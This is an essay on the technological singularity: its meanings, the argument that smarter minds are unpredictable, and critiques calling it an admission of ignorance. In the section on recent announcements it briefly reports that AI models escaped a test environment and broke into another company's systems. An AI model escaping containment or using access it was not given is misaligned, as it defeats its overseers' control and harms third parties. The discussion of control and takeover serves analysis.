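# The technological singularity as an admission of ignorance, and what the charge means for forecasts of transformative AI

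## What people mean by a singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes history. The word comes from mathematics and physics. A function has a singularity where it has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0, and the equations of general relativity break down in a similar way at the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology use the word in quite different senses. Some mean that progress will become extremely fast, some that machines will design better machines in a runaway loop, and some that nobody alive today can foresee what comes afterwards. Critics object to the last claim in particular, which they see as an admission of ignorance rather than a forecast. Whether this objection applies to a writer depends on which sense the writer means, and writers often don't say.

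### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technology, though only a second-hand account survives. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before. In Ulam's brief account, von Neumann described acceleration and the end of a familiar way of life, but did not mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date. He also made no claim about prediction. A person can know that an old way of life is ending and still have a fair idea of what will replace it.

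In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would do it better than we do and could build a successor better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now means a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next one faster or larger. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

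Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its rate. A machine might be able to design a better successor and still need fifty years to do it, and the next step might be harder. Good also said little in that passage about the world afterwards, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge criticized this omission in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences: such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

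In 1983, Vinge described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all*). He gave a fuller account in his 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. Once such minds drive progress, he expected it to go much faster and to include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

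Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, and he thought ordinary progress alone would leave us with a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He argued that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable, by analogy with the gap between humans and animals.

Vinge's essay contains no equation and no threshold by which an observer could tell that the singularity had arrived. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he answered that he had only analogies. Yet he did not hold strictly to the idea that nothing can be known, and he made ordinary forecasts, some of which could turn out wrong. He thought human extinction possible, and he expected niches for machines of roughly human ability inside larger systems. He named a window of 2005 to 2030, and wrote that if the singularity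 were never going to happen, we would see hardware performance level off early in the twenty-first century because people had failed to automate the design work behind it.

In his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil changed the term's meaning again. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Kurzweil kept the idea of machines exceeding humanity's collective intelligence and added that people would merge with them through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. He also relied on trends, arguing in his "law of accelerating returns" that each stage of technology supplies the methods for building the next, so that progress is exponential and the exponent itself grows. Kurzweil was much more confident about the future than Vinge, who used the same term but saw an opaque wall.

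### Nine meanings and three groups

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. Some overlap, and others are incompatible.

| Meaning | What it claims | Some of the people Sandberg lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil |
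| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | The computer scientist Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being | The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded |
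| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to posthuman successors | The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | The physicist Didier Sornette |
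| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow | The physicist Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Two people could agree that a singularity is coming and expect opposite things, since some definitions have progress speeding up, while at an inflexion point it begins to slow down. Hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, the last row of the table, but Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume a literal infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Of the nine definitions, only the prediction horizon includes the failure of forecasting.

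Sandberg sorted the more common uses of the term into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credited the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 had commented on Vinge's essay and identified three claims in it, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds beyond the human level come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that we cannot now learn much about the world after the singularity, which is stronger than saying that we know little about it.

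Vinge seemed to hold all three claims together, but each can be true alone. If a technology assembled goods atom by atom and spread through the economy within a few years, while human engineers did all the design, that would be close to Verticality without Superintelligence. Bostrom considered this case but thought the design problems would slow things down too much for it to count as a singularity. If a machine could out-think every human but cost so much to run, and had to wait so long for the results of laboratory experiments, that the economy grew no faster than before, that would be Superintelligence without Verticality. A general nuclear war would make the following century very hard to foresee, while technology went backwards and no superhuman mind existed. That would be Unpredictability, or something close to it, without the other two.

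Machines could become superhuman and progress very fast while some useful predictions still hold. This combination matters most for the dispute, and Bostrom thought it likely. He expected, for example, that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He regarded whether such a future would contain a singularity as a purely verbal question, but one that people should settle to avoid misunderstanding one another. He also regretted that some writers had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because he thought it created a mental block.

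### The charge of ignorance and the modellers' answer

A few terms help distinguish these claims. A *prediction horizon* is a supposed point in the future beyond which present knowledge supports no useful forecast. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people describe it by its speed and causes. Sandberg distinguished a local takeoff, in which one system or a small group gets ahead of the rest, from a global one that involves the whole economy, and either could happen on any time scale from that of computers to that of history. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to or greater than that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't specify how the change happens. Systems that never surpassed people at everything could meet it, as could AI whose effects economists had forecast quite accurately.

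The charge of ignorance is that calling the future unpredictable beyond some point describes the limits of the observer's knowledge. A forecast has to favour some outcomes over others, so that events can count against it. The statement that nobody can tell what will happen favours none, since it is compatible with abundance, extinction and a world much like the present one. People in 1800 could have said the same of the year 2000, and it would have told them nothing about electricity or aircraft. The point at which prediction fails also depends on the observer, because someone with better models may be able to predict further ahead. On this view, "the singularity" is a name for the limit of our knowledge, and people who speak of it as an approaching event mistake that limit for something that will happen in history.

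People who build models of takeoff answer that their forecasts do not stop at the horizon. They write down what drives AI progress, such as research effort, computing power and the difficulty of finding the next improvement, put numbers or ranges on each, and work out what follows. Sandberg defended the practice in modest terms, writing that models are useful because "they force us to show our assumptions", and that their predictions may matter less than showing how changing an assumption changes the outcome. An equation can also be useful if it fits present and near-future growth well but stops applying later, when some factor it leaves out takes over. The modellers accept that much about the period after takeoff is uncertain, but they hold that this uncertainty can be stated, divided into parts and reduced.

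### Announcements that the singularity has begun

The term is still ambiguous. Since early 2025, several heads of technology companies have announced that the singularity is near or already here, but they seem to mean different things by it.

On 23 February 2025 the entrepreneur Elon Musk declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, a mathematician who quotes both, takes the event horizon to be a point of no return, which we would cross by building a system that can improve itself autonomously. On that reading, Musk and Altman were claiming that an intelligence explosion was about to start or had already started. Klainerman doubts this. He grants that existing systems can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but says none comes close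 to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. An event horizon is also a boundary from behind which no light escapes, however, so the phrase could equally describe a prediction horizon.

By January 2026 Musk was saying that we had entered the singularity. That statement alone fits almost any row of the table, though his earlier phrase suggests a point of no return. Altman agreed on a podcast in July, and his meaning is a little clearer. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity* (2026) connects his remark with his essay of the previous year, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he expected gradual change as AI takes on more research, coding and scientific work. That sounds like accelerating change, perhaps with the early part of an intelligence explosion. But the newspaper defines the singularity as the point where progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. That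 definition fits poorly with Altman's expectation that the transition would be "hugely positive", which implies a view of what comes after it.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been more careful and puts humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea*, he also predicted that AI could be 100 times as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. An effect that large would meet the above definition of transformative AI many times over, and predicting its size assumes that we can say something about what comes after the singularity.

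In an August letter to investors, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they conceded that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. Stripe's evidence, as Kahn reports it, is that the number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median business among its new customers of 2026 earned 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage. These large increases may well be due to AI, but they come from one firm's customers. An analysis of US census data that Kahn also cites found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 and roughly no growth in the formation of larger ones. None of this requires greater-than-human intelligence. The Collisons appear to mean accelerating change, and since they say they have been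 running the company "on that basis", they evidently think one can plan for it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most considered statement on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told his audience. In the text he published afterwards in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) explained that he meant AI raises the pace of scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He cited solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Most of this is evidence that AI can do research at the frontier. It doesn't settle whether science as a whole has sped up, and on that question Clark spoke mainly of the coming years.

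In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he had put the chance of an AI system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. So under his definition, the singularity that he declared open in October does not require AI to have already started the cycle of self-improvement that Good described.

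Clark also quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he did not adopt Vinge's prediction horizon, since he went on to use a model himself. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Growth of a little over 9% a year would be extraordinary, but anyone can check that figure against the official statistics by 2030.

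Soon after Altman's podcast appearance, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives announcing the singularity had defined it. The complaint is fair to Musk and Altman, who made only short declarations, but less fair to Clark, who spoke later and gave a definition. Marcus tried several meanings and found that none applied. He rejected one of them, technology beyond human control, on the grounds that we can still switch the systems off. This is perhaps his most contestable answer, because a few days before the podcast OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marcus replied that a person had started the test and that OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off.

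If the word means merging with machines, as it does for Kurzweil, that has plainly not happened. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus had a list of ten tasks, taken from an earlier bet, that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current systems could do no more than two. He said much less about the third meaning, a moment past which we can no longer look ahead. He did not think we were there yet, and he referred to an entrepreneur's post that dismissed the recent talk as public relations. He named no test for this meaning, and it is hard to say what one would look like, because no list comparable to his ten tasks measures how far ahead a person can see.

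## The argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

The claim that nobody can see past the singularity rests on the argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted, which Vinge first met as a problem in writing fiction. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" he had in mind an important sequel about the first human being with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down whenever a writer imagines an intelligence greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, opens with his recollection of the episode.

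By 1993 Vinge had extended this lesson to the whole future. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", so near that even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie behind it.

### The steps of the argument

In steven0461, in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the reasoning takes three short sentences. Suppose you could always predict what a superintelligence would do. Then you would be a superintelligence yourself. But you are not one. Yudkowsky had given a fuller version in his essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog. He credited Vinge with both a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours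 will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that they will make it absolutely unpredictable, and it needs an argument along these lines:

1. Minds more intelligent than any human will come into existence.
2. Once they exist, their choices will determine the course of events.
3. Anyone who can predict exactly what a mind will choose must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
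4. No human will be as intelligent as these minds.
5. So no human can predict exactly what they will choose.
6. So no human can predict the course of events once they exist.

Anyone who accepts this argument has to give up some other popular claims about the singularity. Yudkowsky's example was a person who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like. That forecast depends on what those smarter minds will do, which cannot be predicted if the argument is right. The strong form of the intelligence explosion has the same problem, because it is a forecast that progress will rapidly reach physical limits after such minds arrive.

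Superhuman minds might also exist without running everything, in which case the second premise fails. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and had Vinge answer them. One commenter, the physicist Michael Nielsen, doubted that very intelligent machines would want or be able to dominate every area of human life, and noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president. He thought people would remain as predictable or unpredictable as ever wherever the machines left them alone.

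The third premise is stronger, and chess is the usual illustration. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could make the same moves and play at least as well. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

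The proof works only if being as smart as a machine means reaching the same decisions, however long that takes. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all its computations on paper, though the reader admits that this would take unfeasibly long. The article already allows for this, since it denies only that the programmers can predict the moves without help from a machine. It also excludes games simple enough for perfect play, such as noughts and crosses, where many children know how never to lose and superhuman play is impossible. Matching Deep Blue would require correct predictions throughout the game, so a beginner can still predict a move when it is the only legal one. With these limits, the premise looks right. In a complicated domain, an unaided human who has to answer in useful time can't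 consistently predict the exact choices of a smarter mind.

Vinge would have thought that the appeal to pencil and paper missed the main difficulty. He distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind different in kind. A person with enough years to spare might follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind. For strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows, so our ideas of self and of good and evil might no longer fit them.

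Hanson rejected the ranking of minds behind such comparisons. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Because humans have general language and fairly mature sciences of mind, he saw little reason to think that concepts of the new minds could not be explained to us. Vinge answered that he had no decisive argument against this, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Vinge (1998) said in *Singularity* that he had distilled a much milder claim from the discussion, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is close to Yudkowsky's core claim. In the same exchange, Vinge added that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

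### Predicting the winner without the moves

To get from unpredictable choices to unpredictable events, the argument needs an assumption that the numbered version leaves out. It has to assume that someone who can't predict each choice can't predict what the choices will add up to. In chess this is false, and the rating system named after the physicist Arpad Elo lets us put a number on how false it is. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

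E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Take an engine rated 3,600 and a human rated 2,800, which is about the level of a world champion. The exponent is −800/400, or −2, so the engine's expected score is 1/1.01, about 0.99. Over a hundred games it might win 98 and draw two. (Engines earn their ratings mostly against one another, so 3,600 is only roughly comparable with a human rating.) The human could not name the engine's next ten moves, and neither could anyone in the audience, but a person who has never learned the rules of chess can do this sum.

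As the gap in strength widens, an onlooker can say less about the stronger engine's moves but more about the result. With a lead of 1,200 rating points, the expected score is 0.999. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 in 1997 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 rating points, though six games are weak evidence, and a careful forecaster with that figure would not have been confident about who would win the match. The Arbital article uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind of being unsure of the moves but confident of the result. It notes that anyone in this state has already rejected the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

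They illustrate how odd this state is with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. Even a novice can do this without being systematically wrong, for instance by giving each of twenty legal moves 5%. RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each player's next move, yet should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

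A simplified game shows why. Suppose it lasts forty moves, that in every position only one move keeps the win in hand, and that the spectator gives this move a probability of 60%. RandomBlue finds all forty with a probability of 0.6 to the fortieth power, or about one in 750 million. Deep Blue, if it is strong enough, finds them all because it picks each move for being good. The spectator's doubt comes from being unable to see which move is best, and it does not affect Deep Blue's choice. A surprising move from RandomBlue is therefore probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means that the spectator has overlooked something. Someone who could work out every line of play to the end would not have the spectator's doubt.

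### Goals and constraints

A spectator can make this forecast only because they know what counts as a win, that Deep Blue plays to win, and that it can make only legal moves. If the engine were playing to lose, its skill would make a loss almost certain, and a forecaster who thought it was playing to win would be 99% confident in the wrong result. The Elo formula also requires a record of past games, which nobody will have for the first mind of its kind.

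Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses chess to show how rules make a smarter player partly predictable. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not reach out and upset the board. Nobody has a complete list of legal moves for a superhuman mind acting in the world, but we do know some of the limits. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The laws of physics as we know them also rule out signals faster than light.

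In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly a pinball's path becomes unpredictable. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. Over twelve bounces it grows by a factor of 5 to the twelfth power, roughly 244 million, which is enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one as wide as a disk. A superintelligence's uncertainty would grow at the same rate unless it rebuilt the table. We can therefore predict that a much smarter mind would fail to forecast the ball's path beyond about twelve bounces, without being nearly as smart ourselves.

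How far such knowledge goes depends on the domain. Arbital's contributors, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, say we should expect surprises in human psychology, because it is complicated and has often turned out to have unsuspected weaknesses. They also ask why our generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe, when the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth. Nielsen, who made the case for physical limits in 1998, was unsure how much could be said about future social, political and economic institutions, since we forecast these badly even now. But he argued that we can call an event predictable without being certain of it, as long as we can give some outcomes a higher probability than others. This is a sensible standard, and ruling out some futures is a first step towards meeting it.

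### Bostrom's candidates

Bostrom's comment in Hanson's collection contains three proposals about what we might know of the world after the singularity. In the most concrete, he forecasts that a superintelligence would spread rapidly through space. He gives no argument for this in the comment, but one follows from instrumental convergence, the idea that minds with very different ultimate goals would still want many of the same means. Matter and energy are useful for nearly any goal. Similarly, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Bostrom also disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that the universe looks dead because older civilisations are too strange for us to interact with. If superintelligences do spread as Bostrom forecast, our empty sky is some evidence that none has arisen near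 us for a long time.

Bostrom's second candidate was competition. If several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, one would expect them not to throw away resources that a rival could use against them. But he suspected that there might be no such competition, and if a single system controlled everything, this kind of reasoning would support few predictions.

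His most ambitious proposal, the *track hypothesis*, would allow much more detailed predictions. It starts from the fact that we, or people much like us, will create the first superintelligences and so can influence what they value. Their advanced technology would let them make the world conform to those values. To predict the outcome, we should therefore ask what the most influential people are likely to value when the first superintelligence appears. There might be only a fairly small number of possibilities. Each corresponds to an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued, and once events are on the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it.

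One objection is that the goals are themselves uncertain. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence might accidentally end up with unintended values, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. He could conceive of one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build it. His argument addresses designers who would choose a perverse goal, but not those who intend a sensible one and fail, and the track hypothesis depends on those designers succeeding. Even their intention may be too vague to yield a forecast. Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

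Vingean uncertainty lets us be confident that a capable system will reach its goal, but it doesn't help us identify that goal, which limits how well we can predict the outcome. Suppose forecasters think four goals equally likely, each leading to a different world. If the system reaches its goal half the time, each of the four worlds has a probability of 12.5%. If it reaches its goal 99% of the time, each has just under 25%, and further gains in intelligence can hardly raise that figure.

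Still, this obstacle is different from the one in Vinge's argument. A person may not need to be as intelligent as a system to learn its goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, even if we can't predict its exact actions. Whether this is possible for a particular system depends on how the system works and how good the inspection methods are, and the argument about equal intelligence doesn't settle either question.

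Bostrom also thought that some limits would remain even if we knew the goal exactly. We might be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would satisfy it. He could not say, for example, what a universe containing the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like. We might also be unable to imagine what it would feel like to live there. In that sense, he allowed, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could still predict many aspects of their behavior.

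### Programs that nobody can predict in general

Yampolskiy sets his proof beside some theorems from computer science. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. A property of a program's behaviour, such as ever printing the word "hello", is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property.

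No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will print "hello". This follows from an older result by Alan Turing, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect detector for programs that print "hello". For any program P that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs P and then prints "hello". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the detector would tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every such P, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

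The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible program. Anyone can predict what a program will do if its only instruction is to print "hello" and stop. Engineers can also prove things about much larger programs, particularly if they wrote them with proof in mind. And anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. So the theorem leaves open whether we can predict a particular AI system, even a superhuman one.

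Rice's theorem also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies to simple programs as well as intelligent ones, and it limits a superintelligence analysing arbitrary programs just as it limits us. Programmers have worked within this limit since 1953, so it gives no reason to expect a prediction horizon at the point where machines overtake people.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility comes closer to what Vinge had in mind. The only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. If an AI system's thinking were like this, nobody could know its decisions before it made them. But irreducible processes can sometimes be predicted in less detail, as a study that Yampolskiy himself cites shows. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes its state according to its neighbours. They found that some irreducible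 automata become predictable at a coarser level of description, where a simpler automaton reproduces their large-scale behaviour without the small details. Similarly, we can usually predict what a gas will do without following its atoms.

A superintelligence's effects on the world might lack a useful coarse description, since no general theorem guarantees that every process has one. But someone would have to show that, and Yampolskiy does not claim to. His result is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its ultimate goals. He grants that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that we can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the intermediate steps. He concludes that we can never make AI 100% safe but can still aim for safer AI. That advice would make little sense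 if we could predict nothing about a superintelligence's effects.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued much earlier that nobody can predict the future course of history, and his argument involves no superhuman minds. He was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that we can use laws of history to foretell its next stages, as Marxism does. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". As *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the argument, the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history.

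The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, whose usual defence resembles Vinge's argument. If we could predict the content of a future discovery, we would already have made it. Someone who knew next century's physics could write it down today, just as someone who knew Deep Blue's next move could play it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects to this defence on the grounds that the tautology "we don't now know what we don't now know" doesn't establish how much of tomorrow's knowledge we lack today. Similarly, a professor can't prove that his students will fail some questions by observing that they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection is logically correct, though its author grants that history is full of discoveries nobody expected and would bet on more. Popper's premise is therefore best read as a very plausible generalisation from experience.

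A forecast can also be right in outline without containing the discovery. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television with no idea how to build it. Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

Popper's argument is awkward for the singularity mainly because it is so general. It applied to people in 1800 as much as it does to us, and he meant it to cover any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own future results. A superintelligence would be no better than we are at foreseeing its own discoveries. On Popper's view, everyone always has a prediction horizon, which moves forward as knowledge grows. Machine intelligence could bring that horizon closer in calendar time. If forecasts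 stay useful until science has made another fifty years of progress at today's pace, and research becomes ten times faster, they will stay useful for only five years. That loss would be serious but gradual, and forecasting would not suddenly become impossible on a particular date.

Popper's argument also applies to forecasts of the singularity itself. Christian Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, used it against futurists such as Kurzweil. He thought they were giving personal predictions a scientific status that they lack, though he did not object to making such predictions. The same criticism applies to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, because creating superhuman intelligence would require knowledge that nobody yet has. Vinge could reply that he was predicting only the event, as others had predicted television, and did not need to know how anyone would bring it about.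 But if outline forecasts are legitimate before the singularity, it takes a further argument to show that they become impossible afterwards.

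## The charge that the idea only names our ignorance

Critics who say that "the singularity" only names our ignorance make at least four different complaints. Some say that the idea stops inquiry, some that it contradicts itself, some that nobody can test it, and some that it mistakes a limit on what an observer can foresee for an event in history. One of these complaints can apply to a writer even if the others don't.

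All of them came up in the symposium that Hanson organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment. Vinge replied to those who did, and the argument then continued for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge wrote in his reply that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. The commenters mostly accepted that such machines could be built and objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

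### The comparison with the will of God

The Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted Sandberg's complaint in his comment for the symposium. Sandberg had been discussing the "Transcension", a version of the singularity in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He said that many discussions of it close with the statement that we cannot predict anything about the world afterwards. He thought this statement ended all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers, and left many people feeling helpless.

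Hanson used the comparison to criticize Vinge. He wrote that the word "unknowable" kept many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

Bostrom, who had also complained of a mental block, drew the most serious practical consequence. If we believed that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we could not anticipate how our present actions would affect that world. If two laboratories were about to build the first superhuman mind, and one had spent years checking its machine's goals while the other had not checked at all, a strict believer in the prediction horizon could not say which should go first.

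Nielsen had met a different excuse for giving up on prediction, which he called the Defeatist Hypothesis. It says that prediction is pointless because new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow. He answered that even if technology will do that, we still know very little about what the laws of physics allow. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. People had overlooked this limit for half a century, although it follows from elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is right, the limit applies to a superintelligence too.

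Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, proposed continuing the inquiry by collecting all the scenarios, including those without a singularity, and listing the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes an axis of a table, and an empty cell marks a kind of scenario that nobody has developed. Five yes-or-no questions would give 32 cells. Vinge found this attractive and said that a science-fiction writer would find stories in almost every cell.

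Vinge conceded most of what Hanson wanted, though he didn't rebuke his fans. He wrote that speculating about superhumans was fun and that, if the takeoff was slow, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so". He had never told people to stop thinking about the post-singularity world. In 1993 he had advised them that their best guesses about it would come from considering minds different in kind from ours, rather than faster human minds.

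The complaint is therefore fair when made against people who treat the horizon as a reason to stop investigating, and less fair against Vinge. It also can't show that the horizon doesn't exist, since a claim may discourage inquiry and still be true. Mathematicians rightly stopped looking for a way to trisect every angle with compass and straightedge after Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there is none. Nobody has a comparable proof about the singularity. The argument that we can't predict minds smarter than ours shows at most that we can't foresee their exact choices, which leaves plenty to investigate.

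### Knowing the date but not the result

Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens by forecasting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. It then names four possible causes and a range of dates. Such a detailed forecast seems hard to reconcile with describing the event's results as unknowable. Hanson thought Vinge clearly did not believe this description, because Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what would come afterwards.

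Yudkowsky's comment for the symposium is a clearer case. He was then a very young enthusiast, and he wrote that the singularity would happen and that no one could avoid it. His answer to what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, but his answer to whether the singularity was a good thing was "Yes". He admitted that he couldn't model it, yet he was sure enough that its probable moral value vastly outweighed humanity's, because superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. That is a very optimistic forecast about their motives, which he later gave up. He could not have ranked life after the singularity above life today if he truly had nothing to say about it.

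Vinge found Yudkowsky's essay appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

A defender can reply that we can know when and why something will happen, and what is at stake, without knowing how it will turn out. Someone on trial may know that the jury will return tomorrow and that the verdict will mean either freedom or ten years in prison, without knowing which it will be. But that person does know the two possible verdicts. Knowing the stakes means knowing something about the range of outcomes, so this reply can't rescue the view that we know nothing at all about the outcome.

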